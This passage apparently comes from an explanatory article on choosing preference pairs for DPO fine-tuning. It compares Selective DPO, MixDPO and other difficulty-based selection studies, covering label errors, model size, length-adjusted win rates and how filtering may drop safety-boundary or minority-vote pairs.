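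Even accurate flipping can't repair every bad pair. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that removing suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping them. One method flagged a pair when most of six reward models scored the rejected response above the preferred one. On a dataset of safety preferences, the trained model's average reward was 6.3 with the original data, 8.5 after removing the flagged pairs, and 3.2 after flipping them.

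Yeh and Li then read 50 pairs that this method had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt could be very good, so flipping the label didn't help. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, and flipping them made them wrong.

Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that labelling errors are common among the hardest pairs. One prompt asked whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets followed from the text before it. The preferred response was a gushing paragraph that began "Oh my gosh!", and the rejected response was "Yes." Rejected responses in the easiest pairs also use this style, so a reference model would have learned to score it poorly.

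Pairs of medium difficulty had correct labels, but their tasks required skills such as long addition or translating Japanese into Filipino. Gao and colleagues show only three pairs at each level, but the examples suggest that the hardest pairs are a mix of labelling errors and tasks the model can't yet do. The decline was also larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

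### Larger models could use more of the data

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues trained each model ten times on the Argilla data, sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to find where performance peaked.

| Model size | Best share of the data to keep |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

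If every pair after the 64% mark were mislabelled, a larger model probably wouldn't benefit from training on more of them. But its reference models may also rank pairs better, placing more of the errors at the very end. The larger model could then train on more of the data before reaching those errors, even if it is no better at learning from difficult pairs.

The share rises by about 8 points each time the model doubles in size. Three sizes from one model family are too few to predict that a model with roughly 70 billion parameters could use the whole dataset, as this trend would imply, but they are a reason not to apply a small model's cut-off to a large one. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own.

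### Later results disagree about which pairs to keep

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues reran Selective DPO while testing a rival method. They used UltraFeedback for the first three models below and a different dataset for the last. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Selective DPO | Length-adjusted, DPO | Length-adjusted, Selective DPO |
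|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3% | 1.1% | 19.5% | 3.3% |

The raw win rate rose for the first three models, but the length-adjusted rate rose only for Qwen. Longer responses may therefore explain more of the original gain than it appears from Gao and colleagues' figures. The Instruct model's collapse looks more like failed training than the usual harm from dropping pairs. Pang and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing better.

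That method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently. DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two responses, so it falls even when the preferred response becomes 10 times less likely, if the rejected one becomes 100 times less likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that this happens most when the two responses are similar. For those pairs, MixDPO trains the model to imitate the preferred response and does not use the rejected one.

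With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, but only when imitation covered the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. When it covered about half the dataset, the rate fell to 3.8%.

Imitating the preferred response makes sense when both responses are good, because the model learns something useful even if the label is barely better than chance. It is riskier at a policy's boundary. If raters are split between complying and refusing, the model learns only one side's answer.

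Pang and colleagues also define difficulty differently, as a small gap between the scores that a language model gave the two responses. Gao and colleagues found that such gaps barely differed between pairs with low and high validation loss, so the two groups may be calling largely different pairs difficult.

Other work favours pairs in the middle. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how closely each pair's training update matched the update a separate validation set would produce. In two small models, pairs with the poorest match worsened performance, those with the closest match eventually caused overfitting, and those in between gave steady improvement. The paper's faster selection method, which drops both extremes, usually outperformed training on all the data in models with up to 8 billion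 parameters.

The models still improved when trained only on the dropped pairs. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way beat its starting version 64% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 78% after training on all the pairs and 84% after training on the selected pairs. *AIR* (2025) also recommends using DPO pairs in which both responses score highly and their scores differ moderately.

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) examined difficult prompts rather than difficult pairs. Models trained by DPO on their own responses gained less from the hardest quarter of prompts than from equally large random samples of the rest, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

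The clearest contrary result is in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025). They ranked pairs by g, computed with an already aligned model, and trained on the hardest 10%, which they call boundary cases. These pairs have the smallest g and therefore the highest loss. On four datasets, training on them gave a length-adjusted win rate 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%, and on three of the four it also beat training on the full dataset.

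Qi and colleagues also report beating Selective DPO, but the comparison is unfair to it. They gave every method 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback and found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as based on margins and reward-model uncertainty, but it uses validation loss.

Qi and colleagues justify selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps by showing that these produce larger updates. This justification depends on well-labelled data, because a mislabelled pair also produces a large update, but in the wrong direction. Yet the method selects the most negative gaps first, where labelling errors are likely to be more common. The method's success suggests either that the datasets they used had few such errors or that the aligned model ranked pairs very differently from reference models trained on the same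 data.

The case for training on hard examples is stronger when a program can check the answer. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found that they worked best for reinforcement learning on maths and object-tracking problems, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. A difficult sum still has one correct answer, so choosing difficult sums needn't mean choosing bad labels. The largest model in the preference experiments described here also had 14 billion parameters, making it far smaller than leading developers' models.

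### What the chat benchmarks miss

AlpacaEval 2 contains general requests, so it doesn't measure whether dropping hard pairs damaged behaviour at a policy's boundary. Gao and colleagues' maths results show that a model's chat score can rise while its performance on other tasks falls. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after standard DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also attribute it to the removal of difficult maths pairs. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

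Pairs about the exceptions to a safety rule could disappear in the same way. The filter can also turn a split vote into a unanimous one. Suppose 100 raters split 60–40 on a pair and the reference model predicts that split correctly. Each majority label then has a loss of 0.51 and each minority label a loss of 0.92, so a cut-off of 0.7 would keep every majority label and drop every minority one. This effect couldn't show up in UltraFeedback, because its labels come from a language model's scores rather than from several people.

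Qi and colleagues' reward models give a rough indication of what hard pairs can add. RewardBench tests ordinary and difficult chat comparisons separately. On three of the four datasets, training on the hardest 10% of pairs instead of a random 10% helped more with the difficult comparisons than with the ordinary ones. The largest gain was on the Skywork dataset, where accuracy rose from 64% to 78%. But on three datasets, accuracy on reasoning was lower than with random pairs. RewardBench measures how well a model scores responses, not how it behaves, and its difficult chat comparisons aren't necessarily close to a policy's boundary.

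A developer could find out why pairs are hard before deciding whether to drop them. One way is to show a sample to several new raters and give them the option to mark both responses as bad.

| What the new raters say | Likely reason for the high loss | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all reverse the label | Labelling error | Correct the label |
| Almost all confirm the label | A skill or exception the model hasn't learned | Keep the pair and collect similar ones |
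| They are split | Disagreement or an unclear policy | Keep the votes and review the policy |
| They reject both responses | A poor prompt or poor responses | Remove the pair or write a better response |

With five raters for each of 200 randomly chosen hard pairs, this would take 1,000 judgements. It would estimate the share of hard pairs in each row to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether a filter would remove mostly mistakes or mostly the cases the developer set out to collect.
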